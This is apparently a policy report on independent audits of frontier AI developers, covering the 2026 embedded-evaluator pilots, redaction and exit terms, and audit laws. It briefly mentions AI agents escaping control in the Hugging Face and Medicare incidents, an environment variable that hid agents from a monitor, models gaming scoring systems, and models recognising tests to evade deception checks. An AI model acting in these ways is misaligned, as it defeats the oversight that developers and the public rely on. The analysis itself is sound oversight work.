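An AI audit would probably fail this test too, because it is meant to inform people regardless of any lawsuit. The order came from one trial court and gave the report to the plaintiffs rather than the public, but a developer's lawyers would still take it seriously. Sullivan & Cromwell advised companies to consider whether they need a written report at all, and to limit who outside the legal department sees one. Following that advice for an AI audit could keep the findings from the people who might act on them.

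The report is also rarely the only evidence. Capital One gave the plaintiffs material from two of its own internal investigations, and plaintiffs could usually demand a developer's logs and emails too. But the auditor explains clearly what those records mean, and sometimes finds a problem that nobody had noticed. Suppose a developer sees a 10% chance that an audit will uncover an otherwise hidden problem and lead to $200 million in damages. The audit then has an expected legal cost of $20 million, which may well be enough to make the developer decline a voluntary audit.

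Letting courts obtain audit records is a risk for the developer, but it may be the only way for people the developer harmed to get compensation. Lawsuits are also one of the penalties that make audits a deterrent, so shielding every audit record from the courts would weaken the deterrent. Charnock and colleagues conclude that developers will largely have to accept the risk. They suggest that auditors promise to notify the developer of any legal demand and ask the court to keep sensitive material confidential, which seems reasonable. They also mention clauses that would let a developer withdraw before publication. Developers would be most tempted to use such a clause when the findings were bad, so it would protect them by making the audit much less useful to everyone else.

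### Staff time and delay

Hosting auditors takes work, because the company has to vet them, prepare devices and rooms, explain the systems and collect records. The engineers who know most about a safeguard are often the ones the company can least spare. The Frontier Model Forum notes that repeating a developer's tests in full also takes a lot of time and computing power.

Delaying a release may cost a developer more than the staff time an audit takes. If a new model would earn $300 million a month, a 10-day delay would lose the developer about $100 million in early sales, roughly a hundred times the lowest cost estimate for an AAL-2 audit. The developer loses this only if the release has to wait, though, and auditors already inside the company can do much of their work while the model is still in training. This is one advantage of the continuous assessments that Charnock and colleagues recommend.

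Missing a problem can also be expensive. OpenAI said that the Hugging Face incident "temporarily slowed model development" and "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". Nobody can show that an earlier audit would have prevented the incident, so it doesn't prove that audits pay for themselves. But developers should weigh the cost of an audit against the possible cost of missing a problem.

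Standard contracts and a single staff member to coordinate requests can reduce the burden on developers. A developer may also reuse the evidence, for example in the summaries of internal risks that California requires from frontier developers every three months by default. Charnock and colleagues expect the work to strain auditors more than developers, because few organisations can do it and each visit takes people away from other tests.

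### Being inspected while rivals are not

A developer that volunteers for an audit takes on legal and reputational risks that its rivals avoid. Suppose there are two developers, and an audit costs the audited company $20 million. Each audit also increases public trust in AI, which is worth $15 million to each developer. If both accept audits, each gains $10 million. But if only one accepts, it loses $5 million while its rival gains $15 million. Each developer is $5 million better off refusing, whatever the other does, so both refuse.

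Whether companies volunteer for audits depends on who benefits from the trust. If the whole $30 million went to the audited company, every company would volunteer. Business customers who compare suppliers can reward an audited company this way, but customers who see AI companies as much the same cannot.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in 2026 that his company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman then made a similar commitment for OpenAI. These commitments weaken the claim that acting alone would put any company at too great a disadvantage, although making a promise does a company much less harm than a damaging report would.

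Unequal treatment is a good reason to audit all frontier developers rather than none, because the outsiders who need the information are no better off when every developer withholds it.

### Which limits are justified

Security justifies the firmest limits on access. A developer can reasonably refuse to let weights leave its control, to let an auditor alter a live system, or to leave the auditor's accounts open after the audit ends. It can also withhold its lawyers' advice, since showing that advice to an outsider may end the legal protection that advice has.

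Trade secrets justify leaving methods out of the public report and setting conditions on access, such as secure rooms and a ban on auditors joining rival developers. They justify withholding a fact from the auditor only if it has no bearing on the claims being audited. If a developer says that its training did not encourage deception but will not let anyone see what the training rewarded, the auditor should decline to endorse the claim and report that it could not check it.

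Details of an unfixed flaw should stay out of the public report for a limited time, but the developer's board and any regulator able to act should receive them. Fear of lawsuits justifies keeping personal data and genuine secrets confidential, but not removing a finding because it would help a plaintiff.

Cost can justify postponing a request or asking for a smaller sample, as long as the auditor says how that limits its conclusions. At OpenAI, the investigators didn't have most of the relevant transcripts until their third visit because of an effort to save time. Neither cost nor competition justifies refusing an audit altogether or hiding its results.

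Charnock and colleagues recommend that auditors get whatever they request unless the developer has a specific reason to refuse, which it should explain to them. This puts the burden of justification on the developer, the only side that knows what it is withholding. But auditors can judge only the reasons they are given, and in a voluntary audit they have little power to overrule a bad one.

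## The terms developers set for on-site auditors

In a voluntary audit, the auditor has to bargain with the developer for access, usually from a weak position. The developer can refuse and invite another auditor, or none. An auditor that rejects the developer's terms can still test public products, but it won't see unreleased models or internal records. The auditor also knows less than the developer about which records exist, and it can't request a log it doesn't know about. A public promise of access helps the auditor somewhat, since the developer then loses credibility by refusing.

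### The September pledges

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei pledged in September 2026 that Anthropic would embed independent evaluators with employee-level access, and that Altman promised the same for OpenAI on 12 September. Reuters reports that Amodei also wanted evaluators to have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed days later that assessors should have "editorial independence".

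Both promises are vague. Employees of a large company don't have access to everything, and a chip engineer sees different things from a safety researcher. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes a workable reading that METR suggested in October, in which evaluators would ideally have access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have", including the training code. The promise about publication covers findings but does not clearly cover the evidence for them, so an auditor could be free to report that a safeguard failed but need permission to publish the transcript that proves it.

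By 22 September OpenAI had published its own principles for outside assessors. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the principles give the company time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. According to Reuters, OpenAI also wanted the two sides to agree on scope and access before testing begins. That is normal in a contract, but it favours the developer, because an auditor can't write a problem into the scope before anyone has found it.

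### The evaluators' own conditions

That month, evaluators published their own minimum conditions in a public letter signed by more than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. According to Reuters, its demands were independent control of findings, broad access to the companies, and protection from retaliation. A company could retaliate simply by not inviting an auditor back, and the Hugging Face investigators admitted that this risk had affected some of their drafting decisions.

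The AI Evaluator Forum publishes AEF-1, a standard on the minimum conditions for evaluators' work. Transluce, a non-profit research lab that evaluates AI models, says it will use AEF-1 to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI. If several auditors record their conditions in the same way, readers can compare the audits and see which developer gave auditors worse conditions.

Auditors also have more bargaining power when they all set the same conditions. If only one of four qualified auditors insists on reading staff messages, the developer can hire one of the other three. If all four insist, the developer has to agree or go without an audit.

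Auditors who hold out together for strict terms can also leave the public worse off. Suppose the benefit of an audit to the developer is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and only the developer knows the figure. Strict terms impose a burden of 60 on the developer and loose terms a burden of 20, so it accepts strict terms 40% of the time and loose terms 80% of the time. If a strict audit is worth 10 to the public and a loose one is worth 4, insisting on strict terms gives the public 4 on average, and accepting loose terms gives it 3.2. But if a loose audit is worth 6, accepting loose terms gives the public 4.8, more than insisting on strict terms would. A law or a customer that required an audit would make the developer much more likely to accept strict terms.

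At the end of September, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that evaluators need access equivalent to an employee's because tests of a finished model could not have caught problems such as the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. A day later, Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposed that evaluators try to verify or falsify specific safety claims by the developer and report publicly. It warned that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions. Six weeks later, Apollo signed up for a pilot that gave it some of what it had asked for.

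### The October dispute over publication

The companies took a tougher position in private negotiations than in public. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators working on their premises would take proprietary information to rivals. One person said the talks between Anthropic and some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October.

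Anthropic told Reuters that the description did not fit all of its discussions. It said it had made clear to evaluators it had worked with before that they control their methods, evaluation criteria, conclusions and what they publish. With new firms, Anthropic reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides got to know each other. A right to approve reports is hard to reconcile with Amodei's wording, even if Anthropic uses it only at the start. It also applies to the auditors with the least bargaining power, since a new firm has no record with the company and probably wants a second contract.

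OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice is to redact confidential information and to let evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions. However, the terms were different in an audit that ended two months earlier. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the evaluators agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had redacted. They said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

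The same two organisations were investigating the Hugging Face attack during some of the same weeks, and in that investigation they could tell readers about redactions that mattered. Readers therefore can't assume that all OpenAI audits have the same publication terms.

One of Reuters' sources said the companies' fear of leaks also led to two proposals on how auditors would work. Company employees would watch the evaluators, and an evaluator embedded at one developer could not work at another at the same time. OpenAI staff had already accompanied the METR and Redwood researchers during the summer audit. The second proposal would protect trade secrets, but it would make each auditor more dependent on a single developer and prevent it from comparing two companies' safeguards while both are current.

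Rumman Chowdhury, a US science envoy for AI under President Biden, told Reuters that without common standards, companies can use access as leverage over what evaluators report. She said evaluators know that access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so.

### The November agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside AI models. Anthropic had said in September that its first embedded evaluator would be Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. The details of Faculty's access and reporting were still unsettled in October.

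| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire | Faculty (at Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Whether models secretly work against OpenAI, and whether it would notice | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a second assessment of its monitoring | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests after training are good enough | Monitoring and debugging training runs by analysing model internals | Unknown |
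| Duration | Four months, with six people | Unknown | Six weeks from early December | Unknown | Unknown |
| Models | Selected public and unreleased models and training checkpoints | Checkpoints from the one run | A handful, at least one of them internal-only | "Deep access" to internal models; details unknown | Unknown |
| Contact with staff | Employees OpenAI authorises; Apollo may suggest names | Unknown | Researchers OpenAI approves | Unknown | Unknown |
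| Who approves the individual auditors | Unknown | Unknown | OpenAI | Unknown | Unknown |
| Payment | Unknown | Unknown | No fee; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace | Unknown | Unknown |
| Redaction | OpenAI may request it for confidential information, including evidence | Unknown | OpenAI may request it for intellectual property and other non-public information | Unknown | Unknown |
| Publication | Two reports | Unknown | One report, on released models only | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; some findings public | Unknown; Anthropic reserves approval over reports by firms new to it |
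| Disputes | Unknown | Unknown | OpenAI contact, then executives and a board committee | Unknown | Unknown |

Apollo's pilot is the largest of those with a known size. If its team works full time, it will spend around 500 working days at OpenAI, while the three investigators of the Hugging Face attack spent at most 18 in total. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo will get relevant code and datasets, records of training runs with the rewards and the models' reasoning, and the ability to query versions of a model from partway through training. Apollo could use this access to check whether training rewarded a model for deceiving its developer, which was outside the scope of the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI limits the access to agreed claims, models and periods, and may withhold information because of security, intellectual property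 or technical difficulty.

This is fairly close to an AAL-2 audit in length and kind of access, but it does not cover how the company makes its decisions.

METR has the most freedom to choose what to look for. According to OpenAI's announcement, as quoted by Mowshowitz, METR will set its own priorities within the selected training run and conduct its own experiments. But OpenAI wrote that it "intend[s]" to conduct the two assessments, and Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) reports that OpenAI and METR were still discussing the scope of the monitoring assessment. In a footnote quoted by Mother Jones, OpenAI describes METR's scope as "less expansive" than METR had proposed in October.

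ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the "primary audience" for Goodfire's work is OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. It may well make OpenAI's models safer, but outsiders deciding whether to trust OpenAI will probably learn less from it than from the other three firms' work.

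Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest account of any of the agreements. Transluce will see models' raw reasoning, selected internal tests, a large number of transcripts and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. It can ask for more during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to agree. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI declined, and how that affected its conclusions. The right to publish refusals is valuable because if OpenAI declined to share the transcripts of a particular test, readers would at least know that those transcripts existed and that Transluce thought they mattered.

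According to Mowshowitz in *AI #197*, Amodei published a second essay about pacing AI development in December that included steps Anthropic had taken on its own. Faculty's terms remain unknown, so it is impossible to say whether Anthropic has kept its September promise better than OpenAI has.

### What a reader learns from a redacted report

Apollo and Transluce have agreed that OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential information before they publish, but both may say publicly if the removals affected their conclusions. Their right to say so makes OpenAI's right to request removals much less harmful.

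Suppose there are 100 audits, 20 of them find something serious, and the developer gets the finding removed from 10 of those reports. If the auditors can't mention redactions, the public gets 10 reports with a serious finding and 90 without one. A reader of any of the 90 knows only that there is an 11% chance that a serious finding was removed from it.

Now suppose auditors can say when redactions affected their conclusions, and always do. They say so in the 10 reports with a hidden serious finding and in, for example, 20 harmless reports where the developer removed genuine trade secrets. Readers of the other 60 reports can be sure that nothing serious is missing. Each of the 30 reports with the statement has a one in three chance of a hidden serious finding, which is high enough for a large customer or a regulator to ask the developer what it removed.

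A warning about redactions is more useful if it is specific. Readers who are told only that "redactions affected our conclusions" have to be careful with the whole report. If Apollo could write, for example, that OpenAI removed the evidence on whether its monitors would notice deceptive reasoning, readers could go on trusting the rest. Apollo's terms let it explain how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them, so it could probably be this specific.

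OpenAI also agreed not to ask Apollo to redact a finding simply because it is unfavourable. This rules out the crudest censorship, but many important findings are both unfavourable and confidential. For example, METR found an environment variable at Anthropic that hid agents from the company's monitor. The finding embarrassed Anthropic, and the variable was a real security risk until the company fixed it. A developer could honestly call such a finding confidential and also be glad to see it removed.

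Readers will still find it hard to check an auditor's reasoning. Apollo may publish a conclusion without the evidence behind it, so readers have to rely on its judgement, and outside experts can't check the data for mistakes. Transluce's reasoning is easier to check inside OpenAI than outside it, because the complete report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also take disputes about redactions to that committee. It calls the committee independent, but the members belong to the foundation whose company Transluce is auditing.

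### Attestation before publishing what staff say

Apollo may publish information it learns from OpenAI employees only if it can establish the point independently or OpenAI formally attests to it in a statement. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

If an engineer tells Apollo that nobody read a monitoring system's alerts for a month, and no log can confirm or refute this, Apollo has to ask OpenAI to confirm it. OpenAI's confirmation would be better evidence than the engineer's remark because the company would be accountable for it. If OpenAI refuses, readers learn that an employee said something about the monitoring that OpenAI would not confirm. They don't learn what the employee said or whether it was true.

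There are decent reasons for such a clause. Employees can be mistaken, and a casual remark in a published report could do damage that is hard to undo. But OpenAI has good reason to confirm remarks that make it look good, so readers could take repeated refusals as a sign that the remarks did not, unless OpenAI could show that confirming them would have revealed secrets.

The clause is riskier for the employees. To ask for an attestation, Apollo has to tell OpenAI what it wants confirmed. If only two engineers on the approved list work on the monitoring system, their managers can easily guess who talked. Apollo could make the source slightly harder to identify by asking for statements on several related points at once, including some that nobody mentioned. But an engineer who understands the procedure may decide to say less, and then Apollo won't know which logs to request. No report would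 show that loss, because Apollo can disclose only the refusals it knows about.

Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who is not on the approved list approaches the assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This deters employees with concerns that the company has not passed on, the people an auditor would most like to hear from.

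### Models that Transluce may study but not discuss

Transluce will have access to at least one model OpenAI uses only internally, but it may publish results only about models OpenAI has released. Of the known terms, this is the most restrictive for outsiders. The Medicare agent was an unreleased model, as was the one behind most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack.

Readers can still learn something indirectly about OpenAI's unreleased models. Transluce is assessing OpenAI's tests as well as its models, and OpenAI may use the same tests on released and unreleased models. If Transluce shows that a test fails to detect deception by a released model, readers have good reason to doubt that test wherever OpenAI uses it.

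A good result on a released model is harder to extend to internal models. Suppose a test catches 90% of deceptive answers from a public model but only 40% from a more capable internal one, because the newer model is better at recognising tests. The public report would be accurate but include only the 90% figure, and a reader who took it as a verdict on OpenAI's testing would be badly misled. OpenAI's board committee would see both figures.

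The ban differs from selective disclosure because it covers good results as well as bad ones, and OpenAI does not choose which to hide. Transluce also announced the ban in advance, so readers know about it. But they can't infer anything from Transluce's silence on an internal model, because Transluce would be just as silent if the model had behaved perfectly.

Transluce may say whether restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions, but it is unclear how far that right extends here, because saying that the internal model had changed Transluce's view of a test would itself reveal a result. The results might become publishable if OpenAI releases the model while Transluce is writing its report, but readers would then get them only after the model had reached customers. OpenAI could solve much of this by letting Transluce publish results on internal models after a fixed delay, with technical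 details removed.

### Leaving an audit early

An exit clause determines what happens if either side ends the audit before the report comes out. It can matter more than the redaction terms, because a developer that can cancel the report doesn't need to redact it.

Suppose a developer expects a damaging report to cost it $50 million in lost business. It will end the audit if it can do so quietly and the auditor must then keep its findings secret. If the auditor may announce that the developer ended the audit, customers will become suspicious, which might cost the developer $30 million. The developer would then accept any report that costs less than that and end the audit if it expected a worse one, so the most serious findings would stay secret. If the auditor may also publish what it has already found, ending the audit does little for the developer except prevent further discoveries.

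An auditor also needs to be able to resign and explain why. Otherwise, its only alternative to finishing a bad audit is to leave in silence. US law gives investors some information about why a listed company's financial auditor resigned or was dismissed. The company must disclose recent disagreements with the auditor, and the auditor writes a letter saying whether it agrees with the company's account.

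Transluce's published terms do not cover what happens to its findings if OpenAI ends the pilot early. They do let Transluce take complaints directly to the board committee. The announcement also gives it some protection, since Transluce has told readers to expect a report and they would notice if none came.

### Who pays

Transluce is taking no money from OpenAI, so it can't lose a fee by publishing a harsh report. But it still depends on OpenAI for computing and, above all, access, as METR did during the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI also still chooses its auditors, whereas the Gujarat experiment took that choice away from the factories.

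Goodfire's financial connection to OpenAI is more unusual. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire declined. Turning down that much money is some evidence of independence, but readers might still wonder how a company would write about a possible future buyer. The announcement lists protocols on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods for this kind of situation.

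An auditor that funds its own work can publish more freely but usually sees less. Gray Swan, a start-up that tests AI models, says it funds its public assessments itself and keeps editorial control of the conclusions, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. Its tests measured how often models exploited gaps in a scoring system instead of doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did so 0.8% of the time and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8% of the time, and Gray Swan published both figures with the companies' names. Customers can use such a comparison when choosing a supplier. But these tests don't show how developers train their models or use them internally, which is why Apollo and Transluce accept restrictions that Gray Swan does not have to.

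### Whether the pilots keep the promise

The critics mainly complain that OpenAI promised employee-level access and delivered much less. Transluce describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's, though broader than outside evaluators have generally had. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' scopes were very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. She also objected that none of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

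Slack messages are probably the most important omission. People write them while making a decision, without an auditor in mind, so they can show that a safety team objected to a release or that nobody answered an alert. An interview months later, with someone the company has approved, is a poor substitute. The messages contain personal matters, legal advice and the secrets of unrelated projects, so OpenAI has good reasons not to share all of them. It could still have a neutral person remove private material from the channels of the teams under review, then let an auditor search them.

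The narrow scope is easier to defend in a single pilot than across all four, since an auditor with six weeks has to concentrate on something. Three of the pilots concentrate on how models behave in training and testing, and the fourth, Goodfire's, on their internals. But many risks depend as much on the procedures around a model as on the model itself. Apollo makes this point in its case for embedded evaluators, citing METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026. Infobae reports that Transluce plans to study in 2027 how OpenAI uses test results to decide whether a model is ready for release. Until someone studies this, outsiders can't learn from these audits whether a bad result would stop a launch, even if they learn that the test works.

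Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, argues that an investigation is not truly independent if the company has the final say on much of what the investigators examine and can set different terms for each of them. Strictly speaking, this is right, and the different terms also make the four reports hard to compare. But they also let each auditor point to a better clause in another's agreement when it renegotiates. If Apollo turns out to be allowed to cover unreleased models in its reports, for example, Transluce could ask why.

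OpenAI replied in a statement to NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list. The first point is partly persuasive, because nobody had run audits like these for long enough to know which restrictions do the most harm. The right to disclose important redactions is also already an improvement on the summer audit of OpenAI's monitoring. Mowshowitz thinks the pilots break Altman's promise, but he is still glad of them because no one was forcing OpenAI to do anything and it chose credible partners.

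The lack of standards is a weaker excuse for terms OpenAI could have settled without them. Altman had already promised employee-like access, the evaluators had published their minimum conditions, and METR had submitted a detailed proposal that OpenAI then narrowed. OpenAI also presented the pilots as supporting its White House accord commitments, without mentioning Altman's stronger pledge. The accord does not say how a review should work.

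The next contracts will be a better test of whether OpenAI means to widen access. Transluce says it and OpenAI intend to do a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access. They have not settled the details.

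## Inspection and audit powers in law

OpenAI's assessors had to negotiate for what they could see and publish. A law can set those terms in advance, and a developer can't escape them by cancelling a contract. But most AI laws passed so far only require developers to publish or report information, and few let an outsider check it.

| Instrument | What a developer has to provide | Who picks the auditor | Applies from |
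|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | On request: documents, information and access to the model, including source code | The European Commission | August 2026 |
| Illinois SB 315 | A yearly audit of compliance with the state's rules | The developer | 2028 |
| California SB 53 | A public safety framework, incident reports and risk summaries | No audit duty | January 2026 |
| California SB 813 | Nothing; would-be auditors can seek state approval | No audit duty | 2028 |
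| California AB 1405 | Nothing; AI auditors have to register | No audit duty | 2029 |
| New York RAISE Act | A public safety framework and incident reports | No audit duty | January 2027 |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | A yearly audit and, from the largest developers, assessment by a licensed auditor | The developer | Still a bill |
| White House accord | Nothing enforceable; companies promise an external auditor | Not specified | Signed September 2026 |

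### What the European Commission can demand

The EU's AI Act gives outsiders the strongest powers in the table. The European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Article 91 lets it demand the documents that the Act makes developers keep, and any other information it needs to check compliance. If that information is not enough, or if the Commission is investigating a risk serious enough to affect the EU as a whole, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model. It can appoint independent experts to do this and demand technical access to the model, including its source code.

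The Commission chooses the experts, so a developer can't pick a lenient one. Refusing access or supplying incomplete or misleading information is itself a violation, for which the developer can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The results go to the Commission, which has to protect trade secrets, so customers and the public may learn little from them.

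These powers would work well for narrow questions. For example, the Commission could ask a developer for a complete list of the tests it ran on a model, and the developer would risk a fine for leaving one out. If the Commission published the list, customers could infer a lot from it.

These powers are weaker for questions about how a company behaves. Neither article mentions entering a developer's offices or interviewing its staff, and an expert who can only query a model and read its code is unlikely to discover that nobody has been reading the monitoring alerts. By contrast, Charnock and colleagues cite US regulations as a precedent for embedded assessments, and one of these gives resident inspectors at nuclear plants "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees". It also forbids the plant to warn its staff that an inspector has arrived.

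The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The agents in the Medicare and Hugging Face incidents were running in training and tests, and OpenAI did not intend to release the Medicare model. The Commission might therefore have had no power to investigate either model.

Developers can show that they comply with the EU AI Act by following a voluntary code of practice. The code requires them to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their riskiest models, but each developer picks its own evaluators. A developer can skip the outside evaluation if its model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, but both must still comply with the Act.

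### Audits against the developer's own rules

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) lists the US laws and bills on independent AI auditing as of October 2026. Of the laws already passed, only Illinois's SB 315 requires frontier developers to have an audit. Under it, large developers must hire a competent and financially independent third party to audit them each year from 2028.

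The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the state's requirements, which include publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risks, but doesn't have to judge whether the framework is any good. A developer that promises outside testing before every "major" release, and decides for itself which releases are major, could pass every audit while testing very little. The auditor would still catch a developer that promised outside testing and did none, which someone reading the developer's website could not do.

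California's SB 53 does not require audits. An earlier draft would have required them every year from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the law. Large developers must publish a framework, report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and send it summaries of the risks from their internal use of AI. The law also bans materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, so OpenAI probably had no duty under SB 53 to report the Medicare intrusion.

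California added two laws about auditors in September 2026. SB 813 lets organisations apply for state designation by showing expertise, independence and documented methods, but developers don't have to use the designated organisations. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors. Both laws could help a hospital or an insurer find a credible auditor, but the developer can still refuse to give that auditor access.

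New York's RAISE Act is similar to SB 53 but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident after determining that it happened. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. A specialist office may learn which questions to ask, but the law does not provide it with an independent audit.

### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would go further than any of the state laws. It defines a developer as "large" if, over the previous three years, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI. A large developer would have to publish a risk framework that meets federal minimum requirements, follow it, and hire an outside auditor every year to check that it does. The developer could pay the auditor's fee, but neither could have a financial interest in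 the other.

A "very large" developer, meaning one that has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion, would also have to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private auditor licensed by the government. The IVO would judge whether the developer's framework and safeguards are good enough, as well as whether the developer follows them. According to Kalkar and colleagues, it would do so twice a year.

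The bill sets a loose standard for safeguards. They are adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, defined as the risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Suppose a model is expected to bring $500 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $100 billion, so the model passes. The developer is also the main source of information about the benefits, so it could win approval by forecasting them optimistically instead of improving its safeguards.

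The bill's reporting rules would improve on the voluntary agreements. Developers would have to justify redactions, and a federal official could set the standard for those justifications. State attorneys general could opt in to receive reports. The bill counts loss of control over a frontier model as a critical incident even if nobody gets hurt, so it would probably cover incidents that SB 53 misses, such as the Hugging Face attack. A summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), the bill's Democratic co-sponsor, gives the maximum penalty as $1 million per violation per day.

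None of this is close to becoming law. The House referred the bill to two committees on 23 July 2026, the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

They are also rewriting it. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the original would have stopped states from adding their own transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties. On 19 November Trahan released an outline under which stricter state laws would survive, but the full text was still not public ten days later. Democrats won majorities in both houses that month, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) says that the form of their AI policy is unclear and that states may move faster.

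### What a licence adds to an audit

A contracted auditor mainly has to satisfy the developer that hired it, but an IVO would also have to satisfy the government. Under the FRONTIER Act, an applicant would submit its methods, its staff's qualifications and evidence of its independence to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence if the IVO lost its independence, if its methods became obsolete, or if models it had verified turned out to lack adequate safeguards. In the last case, the IVO could keep its licence by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient fix that the developer had failed to carry out.

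That exception gives an IVO a strong reason to report bad news, since a warning on file protects its licence. It could also encourage defensive reports. An IVO that lists 200 possible weaknesses has protected its licence, but a regulator may not notice which one is dangerous.

Fathom (2026), a non-profit that developed and campaigns for the IVO model, argues that licensing suits a field in which testing methods change quickly, because the law sets the goal and competing IVOs can improve their methods without waiting for legislators. Fathom also wants the government to be able to push developers to close gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". Without that change, a developer could do nothing about a warning from its IVO for some time.

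The main objection is that developers would capture the IVOs. The auditors in Gujarat could also lose their licences for false reporting, but that did not keep them honest while the plants chose and paid them. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would still choose their IVOs.

Suppose an IVO would lose a $3 million contract if it wrote a strict report, and its licence is worth $20 million in future business. It gains by approving a bad model if its chance of losing the licence is below 15%. Most models with weak safeguards will never cause a catastrophe, so IVOs would not be deterred much if only a catastrophe could expose a bad approval. If the government repeated a fifth of all assessments and spotted three quarters of the bad approvals, the chance would reach 15%. More competition between IVOs could make the problem worse, because a developer would have a wider choice of lenient ones.

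Developers could also influence IVOs without paying them. Kalkar and colleagues point out that the few qualified evaluators often share friends, professional networks and ideas about risk with the developers' staff. They worry that people this closely connected would overlook the same things. Their own organisations evaluate AI, so they would benefit from the broader market they propose, but METR, Apollo and the developers do recruit from much the same pool.

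Another objection is that verification would become box-ticking. Kalkar and colleagues quote a warning that if developers decide which evidence an IVO sees, its work amounts to "reviewing assertions with a stamp on them". They want the IVO to decide and record what evidence it needs before testing starts. An oversight body, either within a regulator or separate from it, would check that the request is proportionate. If the developer objected, a neutral arbitrator would make a binding decision, whereas Transluce's disputes with OpenAI end with a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. An IVO could also conclude that it had too little evidence, so a developer could not pass by withholding records.

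A legal power to see an organization's records can fail if another party holds them. Kalkar and colleagues describe how Michigan's auditor general asked the state's unemployment agency for data about an algorithm it used. The agency depended on an outside software company for the data and did not provide complete and credible records on time, which delayed later audits. A hospital that uses a frontier model would be in the same position unless the law also bound the developer.

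Approval from an independent verification organisation (IVO) can do harm if it carries legal benefits. Connecticut is starting a pilot with up to five IVOs, and companies that pass can use the approval as evidence in their favour in civil lawsuits. That should encourage companies to volunteer, but it also makes a lenient IVO more valuable to a company that expects to be sued. A federal draft from June 2026 would have protected IVOs themselves from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. They could then have published harsh findings with less fear of being sued, but they would also have had less reason to be careful.

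Kalkar and colleagues also object that most of these laws cover only catastrophic risks from frontier models. An IVO could do excellent work under the FRONTIER Act without telling a bank how often a model gives its customers wrong answers, or telling a patient whether a hospital's software works for people like them.

### The White House accord

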